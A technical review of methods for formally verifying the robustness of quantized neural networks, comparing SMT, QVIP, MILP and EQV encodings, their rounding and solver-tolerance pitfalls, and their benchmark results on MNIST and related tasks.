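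These results cover only feedforward networks. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) prove that verification is PSPACE-complete for quantized networks that take graphs as input, with properties expressed through linear constraints.

### Three ways to shrink the formula

The practical half of the 2021 paper starts from Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding, which uses tree-shaped sums. Henzinger and colleagues first compute interval bounds for every neuron in the quantized network. They then simplify the formula in three ways, the first two using those bounds.

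The first technique removes unnecessary clipping. If the bounds show that a neuron's sum is never positive, the formula replaces the neuron's output with 0. If the sum always lies between 0 and the upper limit, the output is the sum. If the sum can cross only one limit, the formula checks only that limit. Both versions of the paper swap the lower and upper bounds in the condition for the unclipped case, so the condition as printed would remove clipping from neurons that need it.

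The second technique uses fewer bits for each sum. Henzinger and colleagues set the general width that rules out overflow one bit higher than Giacobbe and colleagues did, which gives 23 bits for a 6-bit network with 784 inputs. But if the interval bounds show that a particular sum stays between −3,000 and 5,000, 14 bits are enough.

The third technique reuses multiplications. If the formula already contains 3x, shifting 3x left by one bit gives 6x. The technique also reuses a product when two weights are equal or differ only in sign. Such matches are common in quantized networks. In the test network, for example, each pixel feeds 64 neurons, and a 6-bit weight has only 64 possible values.

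Henzinger and colleagues tested the combined method on two 6-bit networks with the same layer sizes as Giacobbe and colleagues' main classifier. One classified MNIST digits, and the other classified Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format. All runs used the solver Boolector, which passes the final logic problem to a separate program, either Lingeling or the newer CaDiCaL. The new encoding used CaDiCaL. The table shows how many images each method solved, with the totals calculated from the published percentages.

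| Radius | MNIST, old encoding, Lingeling | MNIST, old encoding, CaDiCaL | MNIST, new encoding | Fashion-MNIST, old encoding, CaDiCaL | Fashion-MNIST, new encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 of 99 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 76 of 87 |
| 2 | 0 of 99 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 | 7 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| 3 | 0 of 96 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 1 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| 4 | 0 of 97 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 | 0 of 44 | 18 of 44 |

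On MNIST, the median time fell from 8,803 seconds with Lingeling to 2,798 with CaDiCaL, and then to 5 with the new encoding. The claimed speed-up of three orders of magnitude therefore includes a change of solver. When both encodings use CaDiCaL, the new one is about 560 times faster by the median and 44 times faster by the mean (3,931 seconds to 90). On Fashion-MNIST, the median fell from 3,105 seconds to 4.

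These times exclude every run that reached the time limit, which the paper does not give. The old encoding mostly finished checks at radius 1, while the new one also finished many at larger radii, so a comparison on identical images would probably show a larger speed-up. The new encoding still timed out on 73 of 391 MNIST images and 70 of 264 Fashion-MNIST images.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the interval bounds and the simpler clipping. The solver finished 318 MNIST images in 7.9 hours with all three techniques. It finished 316 without reusing multiplications, and 315 in 5.1 hours without the narrower sums. It finished just 88 without the simpler clipping, fewer than the 115 it solved with the old encoding and CaDiCaL. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that narrower sums and reused multiplications create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the quick search that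 Boolector tries before translating the formula into logic gates.

### What complexity classes say about solving times

Henzinger and colleagues' theorem cannot explain why robustness checks on deployed networks are slow, although they suggest it partly explains why quantized verification is slow. Deployed networks have a small fixed width, and robustness is a linear specification, so the problem is NP-complete in both the real-valued and the quantized case. The theorem's proof needs one bit for each combination of values of the "for every" variables, so a 32-bit accumulator can handle only five of them.

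Henzinger and colleagues also give a better explanation, which is the shape of the activation function. A real-valued ReLU has two straight pieces, and once a solver has chosen a piece for every neuron, it can solve the remaining problem with linear programming. A quantized activation is a staircase, with 64 flat steps if the output has 6 bits. After choosing "active" or "inactive", the solver must still work out which step each neuron lands on.

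Alsmann and colleagues overstate what the shared complexity class implies when they conclude that tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. If two problems are NP-complete, each can be translated into the other in polynomial time, but the translated problem may be far larger, and a solver may handle one form much better than the other.

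NP-completeness implies that no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every network unless P equals NP, but it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The new encoding reduced the median MNIST time from 47 minutes to 5 seconds without changing the complexity class, but at radius 4 it failed to decide 43 of 97 images for a network with only 106 neurons.

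## Integer programming for networks with power-of-two scales

Even the improved bit-vector encoding left many images undecided for a network of about a hundred neurons. In response, two groups replaced the SMT solver with an integer program. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives each possible output of a neuron its own yes-or-no variable. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) describes each bit shift with two inequalities. Both encodings are exact for the fixed-point model, and in most tests both tools were much faster than SMT solvers. However, neither encoding can represent the arbitrary scales and zero points of a typical PyTorch or LiteRT network.

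### The arithmetic QVIP models

QVIP describes each kind of number in a network by a configuration ⟨τ, Q, F⟩. The symbol τ states whether the numbers are signed, Q is the total number of bits, and F is the number of bits after the binary point. A real number u becomes the integer

q = clip(round(2^F · u))

Unsigned integers run from 0 to 2^Q − 1, and signed ones from −2^(Q−1) to 2^(Q−1) − 1.

Inputs, weights, biases and outputs can each have their own configuration, and these can change from layer to layer. This is more flexible than Giacobbe and colleagues' scheme, which uses the same number of binary places for all of them. A neuron with integer inputs x₁ to x_k, weights w₁ to w_k and bias b computes

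y = clip(round(2^(F_out − F_in − F_w) · (w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k) + 2^(F_out − F_b) · b))

The products have F_in + F_w fractional bits, and the first power of two converts the sum of the products to the output's F_out fractional bits. The second power of two converts the bias to F_out fractional bits as well. In hidden layers the lower clipping limit is 0, so clipping also performs the ReLU.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. Every number has six bits, four of them after the binary point, so one step is 1/16. The real input is (0.616, 0.114).

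1. Multiplying the inputs by 16 gives 9.856 and 1.824, which round to 10 and 2.
2. The first hidden neuron computes (9 × 10 − 20 × 2)/16 = 3.125, which rounds to 3.
3. The second computes (24 × 10 + 17 × 2)/16 = 17.125, which rounds to 17.
4. The first output is (−12 × 3 + 10 × 17)/16 = 8.375, which rounds to 8.
5. The second output is (13 × 3 + 7 × 17)/16 = 9.875, which rounds to 10.

| Value | Real-valued network | Quantized integer | What the integer stands for |
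|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 0.217 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 1.051 | 17 | 1.0625 |
| Output 1 | 0.499 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Output 2 | 0.640 | 10 | 0.625 |

Both outputs are within half a step of the real values, and both networks assign the second label. The paper's printed constraints omit the minus sign from the weight −12. With a weight of 12, the first output would be 13 and the label would change.

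### One variable for each possible output

Rounding and clipping turn a neuron's output into a staircase, or piecewise constant function. QVIP assigns a Boolean variable, which is either 0 or 1, to each stair. For a 6-bit unsigned neuron these are v₀ to v₆₃, and v₃ = 1 means that the output is 3. If a is the neuron's value before rounding and M is a very large constant, the constraints are

v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1

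y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 63·v₆₃

a < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + … + 62.5v₆₂ + M·v₆₃

a ≥ −M·v₀ + 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 62.5v₆₃

The first line selects exactly one stair, and the second sets the output to that stair's height. The last two lines require a to lie within the stair's interval. In the example, the first hidden neuron has a = 3.125. Only v₃ = 1 satisfies the constraints, because it requires 2.5 ≤ a < 3.5.

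These constraints round ties up, so 2.5 becomes 3. Debbas and colleagues use the same arithmetic, as does the error-bounding tool QEBVerif, but they round ties to the even neighbour, so 2.5 becomes 2. Two verifiers can therefore use the same layer formula and still analyse slightly different functions.

Gurobi, the commercial solver that both groups use, does not accept strict inequalities such as a < 3.5. Zhang and colleagues replace this one with a + ε ≤ 3.5 for a small constant ε. The replacement is exact here because a is always a multiple of 1/16, so any ε between 0 and 1/16 excludes only values that a cannot take.

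QVIP's condition handles tied scores correctly, unlike the one Giacobbe and colleagues published. A wrong label that comes before the right one only has to equal its score to cause a misclassification, while a later one has to exceed it.

The disadvantage of this encoding is that the number of variables grows with the bit width. Each neuron always needs four constraints, but it needs 64 Boolean variables at 6 bits and 1,024 at 10 bits. Huang and colleagues avoid the encoding because they consider many of its variables redundant. Their later tool was faster than QVIP in a rough comparison.

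### Removing stairs that the network cannot reach

QVIP uses interval bounds to remove most of these variables before the solver starts. Suppose an attacker can change each integer input in the example by up to 4. The first input then lies between 6 and 14, and the second between 0 and 6, since it cannot be negative.

The first hidden neuron has a positive weight on the first input and a negative weight on the second. Its smallest value is (9 × 6 − 20 × 6)/16 = −4.125, which clipping raises to 0. Its largest is (9 × 14 − 20 × 0)/16 = 7.875, which rounds to 8. The neuron therefore needs only nine Boolean variables, one for each output from 0 to 8. The same calculation gives the other ranges.

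| Neuron | Possible outputs | Boolean variables before | Boolean variables after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 0 to 8 | 64 | 9 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 9 to 27 | 64 | 19 |
| Output 1 | 0 to 17 | 64 | 18 |
| Output 2 | 4 to 18 | 64 | 15 |
| Total | | 256 | 61 |

The intervals are not enough to determine whether the network is robust, because the ranges of the two outputs overlap. The solver has to search for an input that changes the label. One such input is (9, 3), which is very close to the original (10, 2). It gives a hidden layer of (1, 17) and outputs of (10, 8), so the network assigns the first label.

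Zhang and colleagues tested this simplification on 100 digit images at seven radii from 1 to 30. It greatly reduced the number of variables and the solving time, though less so at larger radii, where the intervals are wider.

### Bit shifts as pairs of inequalities

Mistry and colleagues model hardware that rounds down. An integer-programming solver can divide by 2^F but has no operation for discarding the fraction. To shift an integer n right by F places, they therefore introduce an integer variable y and require

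n/2^F − offset ≤ y ≤ n/2^F,  where 1 − 2^(−F) ≤ offset < 1

For example, shifting 55 right by two places gives 13.75 before rounding. With an offset of 0.75, the integer y must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it can only be 13. The offset works because the discarded fraction is at most 1 − 2^(−F).

If the offset is too small, some inputs have no permitted value for y. The solver then excludes those inputs, and since the verifier treats "no solution" as "safe", it could miss a real counterexample.

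An offset too close to 1 causes a different problem. Gurobi computes in floating point and accepts a number as whole if it is within a set tolerance of an integer, which Mistry and colleagues reduce to 10⁻⁹. They recommend an offset of 1 − 2^(−2B) for the entire network, where B is the total number of bits. The gap between this offset and 1 is about 0.000015 with 8 bits, far above the tolerance, but only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 16 bits, the most they test. At 16 bits, if the exact quotient is 13, the solver could also accept 12. This can produce a false counterexample but not a false "safe" verdict. An offset of 1 − 2^(−F), matched to each shift, would avoid the problem.

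After the shift, the encoding clips the result with a minimum and a maximum, then applies ReLU as another maximum. Each of these operations needs a binary variable, as ReLU does in ordinary integer programs. The number of these variables per neuron does not depend on the bit width, whereas the number of Boolean variables in QVIP doubles with each extra bit unless the intervals remove them.

The paper's formula gives 8-bit numbers a range of −128 to 127, but its worked examples clip at −256 and 255, which would require nine bits. A verifier that used the wider limits would fail to model saturation that happens on 8-bit hardware.

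The two models also differ in how they assign binary places. Mistry and colleagues let each neuron's output have its own type, such as Q3.5, which has three integer bits, including the sign, and five fractional bits. When a neuron receives inputs of different types, it first shifts them to the smallest number of fractional bits any of them has. For example, the Q3.5 integer 111 represents about 3.47, but shifting it to two fractional bits gives 13, which represents 3.25. Biases have twice as many fractional bits as the weights, and the neuron adds them before the shift. In this respect, the model is closer to TensorFlow Lite than Giacobbe and colleagues' model was.

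Rounding down can change the outputs noticeably. In QVIP's example network, with the same weights and the integer input (10, 2), the second output would be rounded from 9.875 to 9 instead of 10. This would make the outputs (8, 9) and reduce the predicted label's lead from two steps to one.

### How the solvers performed

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 networks with 4- to 10-bit weights, 8-bit input pixels, and 74 to 110 neurons, not counting the inputs. They first compared QVIP with Henzinger and colleagues' SMT verifier on four 6-bit networks, at radii from 1 to 4, with a limit of two hours per check. The table gives the number of checks each tool finished with one processor thread, calculated from the published percentages.

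| Hidden neurons | Images | Checks | SMT verifier | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | MNIST | 391 | 315 | 391 |
| 100 | MNIST | 393 | 108 | 366 |
| 64 and 32 | MNIST | 196 | 24 | 122 |
| 64 | Fashion-MNIST | 264 | 193 | 263 |

The SMT verifier took a total of 13.7 hours on the checks it finished. QVIP took less than two and a half minutes on the same checks, a speed-up of about 340 times. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the many if-then-else conditions in the bit-vector formula slow the SMT solver down.

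The two networks with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons came from Henzinger and colleagues, although their paper describes two hidden layers. A second hidden layer made verification much harder. For the network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, QVIP finished only 10 of 49 checks at radius 4, and using 28 threads raised this to 12.

Mistry and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, mostly with 8-bit numbers in Q4.4 format. They mainly compared against Baranowski and colleagues' SMT encoding of fixed-point arithmetic, which translates each formula into bit vectors. The MNIST tasks below test robustness. The vehicle task concerns a network that predicts collisions, and the ACAS Xu task checks that an aircraft system does not recommend certain manoeuvres. TwinStream consists of artificial networks whose output is positive by construction. All integer-programming figures are for one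 thread.

| Task | Checks | Mean time, integer program | Mean time, SMT | Timeouts, integer program | Timeouts, SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 16 | 100 | 8 s | none finished | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST, ten hidden layers of 10 | 100 | 592 s | none finished | 14 | 100 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | 100 | 451 s | none finished | 8 | 100 |
| Vehicle collisions | 500 | 2.7 s | 26 s | 0 | 0 |
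| TwinStream | 81 | 105 s | 238 s | 15 | 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 89 s | 230 s | 40 | 5 |

The time limit was one minute for the smallest MNIST network, two hours for TwinStream and one hour for the rest. With eight threads, the integer program finished every MNIST check. It also finished all 15 checks on another network with two layers of 256 units, where the SMT solver ran out of memory.

Integer programming was less reliable on ACAS Xu. It was faster on average when it finished, but it timed out eight times as often as the SMT solver. Running eight threads with different search settings reduced the timeouts from 40 to 20. Mistry and colleagues think the single-threaded solver became stuck in an unproductive part of the search.

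They also tested an MNIST network with number types from Q2.2 to Q8.8. The integer program's solving time stayed fairly stable, whereas the SMT solver timed out on every check beyond Q2.2. Gurobi represents every variable as a 64-bit floating-point number, so a wider type changes only the variables' bounds instead of enlarging a circuit.

Mistry and colleagues also report speed-ups of 15 times on MNIST and 8.5 times on Fashion-MNIST over Henzinger and colleagues' verifier. There are several reasons to doubt this comparison:

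- The speed-ups are ratios of mean times. The SMT verifier's median was slightly lower, at 5 seconds against 5.4 on MNIST and 4 against 5.5 on Fashion-MNIST.
- The SMT times match those that Henzinger and colleagues had published, so they probably come from a different computer.
- The paper lists 82 and 206 SMT timeouts, while Henzinger and colleagues reported 73 and 70. The larger figures are what remains after subtracting the solved images from 400, so they seem to include images that the SMT verifier never attempted.

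The integer program reportedly finished each of the 800 images within three minutes. Yet Zhang and colleagues found one Fashion-MNIST check at radius 4 that neither QVIP nor the SMT verifier could finish in 24 hours. The queries may have differed, since Mistry and colleagues used a 6-bit type for every node, apparently including the pixels, while the other two groups kept pixels at 8 bits.

### Why more bits helped in QVIP's tests

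Zhang and colleagues also compared networks with 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits at radii of up to 30. Accuracy on MNIST stayed between 96.8% and 97.6%, but networks with more bits were generally more robust and often easier to verify. The table gives the share of checks that QVIP finished within two hours on networks with 100 hidden neurons.

| Bits | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 6 | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 30 |
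|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 96% | 72% | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| 6 | 97% | 88% | 61% | 28% | 69% | 92% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Checks are hardest near the largest radius at which a network is still robust. Proofs are easier at much smaller radii, and the solver soon finds a counterexample at much larger ones. The 8-bit and 10-bit networks probably did so well at medium radii because they stayed robust at larger radii.

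QVIP can also find the largest safe radius for an image by binary search. For networks with 64 hidden neurons, the average radius was 5 at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. These averages include only the searches that finished within two hours, 59 of 100 at 4 bits and 68 of 100 at 6 bits, so they cover different sets of images.

Giacobbe and colleagues had found no such regular benefit from extra bits, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Giacobbe and colleagues used post-training quantization, which rounds one set of trained weights to each bit width, and coarser rounding may happen to make the network robust on a particular image. Zhang and colleagues used quantization-aware training, which produced new weights for each bit width. Their networks therefore differ in more than precision, and because they trained only one network for each combination of layer sizes and bit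 width, some of the difference in results could come from chance in training.

The two results are also less contradictory than they seem. Giacobbe and colleagues found irregular changes at individual images, not in the overall share of robust images that Zhang and colleagues measured. The newer results don't rule out such changes at individual images, and they don't show that extra bits have no overall benefit under post-training quantization.

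### What the fixed-point model leaves out

Huang and colleagues point out that neither tool directly supports the quantization schemes of real deep learning frameworks. Most importantly, neither supports arbitrary scales. Suppose a layer has a weight scale of 0.004, an input scale of 0.02 and an output scale of 0.05. The framework multiplies the accumulator by 0.004 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.0016, so a sum of 20,000 becomes 32. The nearest powers of two are 1/512 and 1/1024, which would give 39 and 20. An engineer could requantize the network with power-of-two scales, but the proof would then apply to the new network.

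Both models also fix every zero point at 0. With a zero point of 10, a layer must subtract 10 from each input before multiplying, and a ReLU on an output with that zero point must clip at 10 instead of 0.

These methods also lack per-channel weight parameters. QVIP uses one weight configuration per layer. Mistry and colleagues allow a separate type for each neuron's output, but all weights within a layer share the same number of fractional bits. This limitation alone prevents the methods from exactly modelling most standard LiteRT convolutions.

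Frameworks also fuse layers, computing several in one routine. A common case is batch normalization, which rescales and shifts a neuron's values by amounts fixed during training. Huang and colleagues explain that a framework can absorb this step into the weights and bias of the layer before it. Neither 2022 layer formula includes batch normalization, so a user would have to absorb it before quantizing the network. A model that kept the two steps separate could round twice where the deployed network rounds once. QVIP does fuse ReLU with clipping.

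Integer programming can also handle scales that are not powers of two, since 0.0016 is as valid a coefficient in a linear constraint as 1/512. But power-of-two scales make the strict inequalities easier to handle, because a neuron's value before rounding is always a multiple of a known fraction such as 1/16. With arbitrary scales, the gap between a rounding threshold and the closest value below it depends on the layer's scales.

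## Encoding the PyTorch quantization scheme as an integer program

EQV, a verifier Huang and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2024, removes the restriction to power-of-two scales. Its integer program accepts arbitrary scales and zero points and treats fused layers as a single step, as PyTorch does. Huang and colleagues call EQV the first formal method to precisely capture the quantization scheme of PyTorch and TensorFlow. The claim is fair for the general formula, but EQV's model is not bit-exact. PyTorch's code rounds ties differently and computes its multipliers in 32-bit floating point, so its output can differ from EQV's even for a neuron with only two inputs.

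### The requantized layer formula

A real-valued neuron computes y = w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k + b. The integer version follows from replacing each real number with s(q − z). If the integers Wᵢ, Xᵢ and Y stand for wᵢ, xᵢ and y, then

s_y(Y − z_y) = Σ s_w(Wᵢ − z_w) · s_x(Xᵢ − z_x) + b

Dividing by s_y and moving the zero point to the other side gives

Y = z_y + m·A + b/s_y,  where  m = s_w·s_x / s_y  and  A = Σ (Wᵢ − z_w)(Xᵢ − z_x)

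Here A is the accumulator, which is always an integer, and m is the multiplier that converts it to the output's scale. The right-hand side is usually not a whole number, so the layer has to round it and make it fit into 8 bits. Huang and colleagues write the whole calculation in four steps:

1. a = z_y + m·A + b_q
2. r = round(a)
3. c = clip(r, 0, 255)
4. Y = max(c, z_y)

Here, b_q is the quantized bias. The last step is the ReLU, with z_y in place of 0. Each neuron can have its own weight scale and weight zero point, which covers per-channel quantization.

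For example, a neuron with no bias receives the input integers 60 and 85, which have scale 0.02 and zero point 10. Its weights are 15 and 25, with scale 0.01 and zero point 0, and its output has scale 0.05 and zero point 3. The accumulator is 15 × 50 + 25 × 75 = 2,625, and the multiplier is 0.01 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.004. The rescaled value is exactly 10.5, and adding the output zero point gives a = 13.5. In real arithmetic, the neuron's output is 0.525, halfway between 0.50 and 0.55, the real values that 13 and 14 represent.

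### Rounding, clipping and ReLU as linear constraints

EQV represents the rounded value with one integer variable r and two inequalities:

r − a ≤ 0.5

a − r ≤ 0.5 − ε

As in QVIP, the small constant ε makes the second inequality strict. EQV replaces a with its full sum over the inputs, so the program has no real-valued variables. Huang and colleagues prefer this because they have found pure integer programs easier to solve than mixed ones. The constraints round ties up. For the example neuron, the first inequality requires r ≤ 14 and the second requires r ≥ 13 + ε, so r must be 14.

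Clipping and ReLU both reduce to taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. To express z = max(x, y), EQV uses two binary variables that must add up to 1, together with a very large constant M:

b_x + b_y = 1

z ≥ x,  z ≥ y

z ≤ x + M·b_y,  z ≤ y + M·b_x

If b_x is 1, then b_y is 0 and z must equal x. If b_y is 1, z must equal y. The paper lists one more inequality, but it follows from the others. A clip takes the maximum with the lower limit, then the minimum with the upper limit, and ReLU is one more maximum.

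Because a ReLU after a clip only raises the lower limit, EQV merges the two into a single clip between z_y and 255, as PyTorch does. EQV then encodes each hidden neuron with three integer variables and four binary variables at any bit width, whereas QVIP uses up to 256 Boolean variables for an 8-bit neuron.

EQV also fuses batch normalization into the layer before it. Batch normalization computes γ(v − μ)/σ + β with fixed numbers γ, μ, σ and β, so applying it to v = wx + b gives another linear function with weight γw/σ and bias γ(b − μ)/σ + β. For example, if w = 0.8, b = 0.2, γ = 2, μ = 1, σ = 4 and β = 0.5, the fused weight is 0.4 and the fused bias is 0.1. An input of 3 gives 1.3 with both the fused layer and the two separate layers.

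The program's input variables are integers too, so EQV also quantizes the limits of the permitted range. Suppose pixel values from 0 to 255 represent brightness from 0 to 1, and the network's input scale is 1/127. If a pixel of 100 can change by up to 4, its nine possible values map to the five integers from 48 to 52. But if the input scale is finer than one pixel step, some integers in the range correspond to no actual image, and a counterexample that uses them may be false.

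### How small epsilon can be

Huang and colleagues argue that a suitable ε always exists because the accumulator is an integer, so a neuron can produce only certain values of a. They don't give the value of ε they used, which has to satisfy two conditions that can conflict.

If ε is too large, the program wrongly excludes some inputs. Suppose ε = 0.01 and a = 13.495. The second inequality rules out r = 13, because 0.495 is more than 0.49, and the first rules out r = 14, because 0.505 is more than 0.5. No value of r remains, so the solver discards every input that leads to this a and may miss a counterexample, as with too small an offset in Mistry and colleagues' encoding. To avoid this, ε must not exceed the difference between 0.5 and the largest fractional part below 0.5 that a can have. In the example neuron, a is always a multiple of 0.004, so that fractional part is 0.496 and ε can be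 as large as 0.004.

If ε is too small, it may have no effect, because EQV, like QVIP, uses Gurobi, which tolerates small errors. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver accepts a constraint that is violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one. With ε = 10⁻⁷, it could therefore accept both 13 and 14 for a = 13.5. The integrality tolerance matters even more, since r = 13.00001 counts as 13 and satisfies the second inequality whenever ε is at most 10⁻⁵.

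For the example neuron, an ε of 0.002 is well above both tolerances and below the gap. Multiplying both inequalities by 250 would be safer still, because every coefficient would become a whole number and the strict inequality would require a difference of at least 1.

Scales from a trained network are rarely so convenient. A first-layer neuron in a digit classifier has 784 inputs. If each input can take nine consecutive integers and each weight can be as large as 127, the accumulator can vary by up to 784 × 127 × 8, or about 800,000. With an arbitrary multiplier, the fractional parts of so many values spread over the interval from 0 to 1, and the closest to 0.5 is likely to be about a millionth away. This is close to Gurobi's constraint tolerance and well below its integrality tolerance, so there may be no ε that satisfies both conditions under the default settings. Most neurons have smaller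 weights and a wider gap, but a large network has so many neurons that some may still have a gap this small.

Users can tighten the tolerances, but Gurobi's integrality tolerance (*IntFeasTol*) cannot be set to zero. Its minimum is 10⁻⁹, and Gurobi warns that very tight settings may make the solver much slower.

The constant M raises a similar problem. Gurobi's documentation gives the example of a constraint x ≤ 10⁶·y, which should force x to be 0 when the binary variable y is 0. But the solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as 0, which allows x to reach 9.999. In EQV's clipping constraints, such an error could let an output exceed its proper value by nine steps. Interval bounds help because they show how large M needs to be.

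These errors mostly admit extra solutions, so they lead to false counterexamples. But Gurobi can also report that a solvable problem has no solution, which EQV would interpret as "safe". Gurobi's documentation describes a linear program that solved normally until the developers rescaled its variables by factors of up to 10⁸, after which Gurobi returned "infeasible or unbounded". The coefficients in that example were far more extreme than those in a typical EQV query. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* also states that the company cannot mathematically prove that the solution to an integer program is optimal. So although EQV is sound and complete in theory, its "safe" verdicts in practice also depend on Gurobi's floating-point arithmetic.

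### Searching for counterexamples and computing bounds

The integer program is slow on larger networks, so EQV adds two faster methods. The first is a gradient search for counterexamples. If it finds one, EQV settles the query without running the solver.

Gradients tell the search how to change each pixel so as to reduce the network's confidence in the right label. PyTorch doesn't provide them for quantized networks, so EQV rebuilds the network in floating point, with the rounding steps included. Rounding is a problem for this method, because a staircase is flat almost everywhere and its gradient is therefore 0. Deleting the rounding steps would restore the gradients, but each layer would then pass slightly wrong values to the next. Huang and colleagues instead replace round(x) with

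round(x) + x − detach(x)

The detach function returns x but makes PyTorch treat it as a constant when computing gradients. For x = 2.7, the expression gives 3 + 2.7 − 2.7 = 3, which is the rounded value. Its gradient is 1, because only the middle term contributes to it. The network therefore computes with rounded values, while the search uses gradients as if each rounding function were a straight line.

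The search uses projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Each of its seven steps changes every pixel by one seventh of the radius in the direction that increases the error, then moves any pixel outside the permitted range back into it. Seven steps are just enough for a pixel to move from its original value to the edge of that range.

The other addition is a bounding stage, which uses Marabou, an existing verifier for real-valued networks. Marabou keeps linear relations between neurons, but it had no rules for rounding or clipping. For rounding, Huang and colleagues use the two inequalities above, which keep r between a − 0.5 + ε and a + 0.5. They rewrite clipping as two ReLUs, which Marabou already handles:

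c′ = max(r, 0)

c = 255 − max(255 − c′, 0)

If r is 300, the second line gives 255 − 0 = 255. If r is 100, it gives 255 − 155 = 100.

If the bounds do not settle a query, EQV passes them on to the integer program.

### Results on handwritten digits

Huang and colleagues trained seven MNIST classifiers, then quantized them with PyTorch's default static scheme. Five are fully connected, such as FC2-256, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The other two, CNN1 and CNN2, each have one convolutional layer, with four and two channels respectively, followed by batch normalization, max-pooling and an output layer. The tests ran on a 20-core processor and used 100 random images at radii of 4, 8, 12 and 16, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

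The table shows total times for 100 images, with the number of timeouts in brackets. A timeout counts as 300 seconds, so the highest possible total is 30,000 seconds.

| Network | Radius | QVIP | Integer program alone | With bounds | Full EQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC1-100 | 4 | 11,751 s (30) | 332 s (0) | 94 s (0) | 104 s (0) |
| FC1-100 | 8 | 30,000 s (100) | 2,598 s (7) | 2,729 s (7) | 1,464 s (2) |
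| FC1-100 | 16 | 28,946 s (96) | 18,925 s (57) | 21,172 s (60) | 6,622 s (15) |
| FC2-100 | 4 | 30,000 s (100) | 4,039 s (7) | 1,581 s (3) | 1,465 s (3) |
| FC2-100 | 16 | 30,000 s (100) | 29,751 s (98) | 28,903 s (94) | 22,725 s (73) |

At radius 4 on FC1-100, EQV was about 113 times faster than QVIP by these totals, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 78. Neither figure compares the tools' speeds precisely, because QVIP ran on differently quantized networks, and Huang and colleagues give the comparison only for reference. They still conclude that avoiding QVIP's one-variable-per-output encoding can greatly improve speed. The size of the gap makes this plausible, but a proper test would run both encodings on the same power-of-two network, which EQV's formula can also represent.

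Comparing EQV's variants with each other is more reliable, because they all analysed the same networks. The next table gives the number of timeouts out of 100 images.

| Network | Radius 4, integer program alone | Radius 4, with bounds | Radius 4, full EQV | Radius 16, integer program alone | Radius 16, with bounds | Radius 16, full EQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC2-256 | 67 | 11 | 10 | 99 | 99 | 50 |
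| FC2-512 | 97 | 16 | 15 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| FC3-100 | 95 | 8 | 5 | 99 | 99 | 54 |
| CNN1 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 11 | 10 |
| CNN2 | 93 | 2 | 1 | 93 | 55 | 21 |

At radius 4, nearly all of the improvement came from the bounds. On CNN1, they reduced the total time from 28,235 seconds to 222. At radius 16, the bounds were too loose to help the fully connected networks, and on FC1-100 they slowed the solver down. There, the improvement came from the gradient search, which quickly found counterexamples for many images.

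Huang and colleagues also ran EQV with a limit of 30 minutes per image. Each cell below gives the percentages of images that EQV proved robust, found a counterexample for, and left undecided.

| Network | Accuracy | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC1-100 | 97.72% | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| FC2-256 | 98.22% | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 6 / 22 / 72 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
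| FC2-512 | 98.33% | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 1 / 7 / 92 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| CNN1 | 95.36% | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 31 / 64 / 3 | 11 / 87 / 0 |

The figures for FC1-100 and CNN1 add up to 98, presumably because the networks misclassified two of the original images. A time limit six times as long made little difference to the hardest cases. On FC2-512 at radius 16, EQV left 78 images undecided with either limit. Running the integer program and the bounding stage on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

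According to the paper, EQV scales to networks more than twice as large as earlier tools could handle. FC2-512 has about 2.5 times as many weights as the largest digit classifier that Mistry and colleagues tested. However, the convolutional network that Giacobbe and colleagues verified at 6 bits had more neurons than FC2-512 (2,238 against 1,818, including the input pixels). EQV's advance is deciding most images at radius 4 on networks of this size with realistic scales. At radius 8, it fails on most images for FC2-512.

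### Robustness before and after quantization

Huang and colleagues' finding that quantized networks resist attack better at large radii depends on counting an image as resistant if the verifier either proves it robust or runs out of time. Quantized networks had more timeouts, so this measure favours them. For three of the networks, the paper also lists how many images changed from robust to vulnerable after quantization and how many changed the other way.

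| Radius | FC1-100, became vulnerable | FC1-100, became robust | CNN1, became vulnerable | CNN1, became robust | CNN2, became vulnerable | CNN2, became robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
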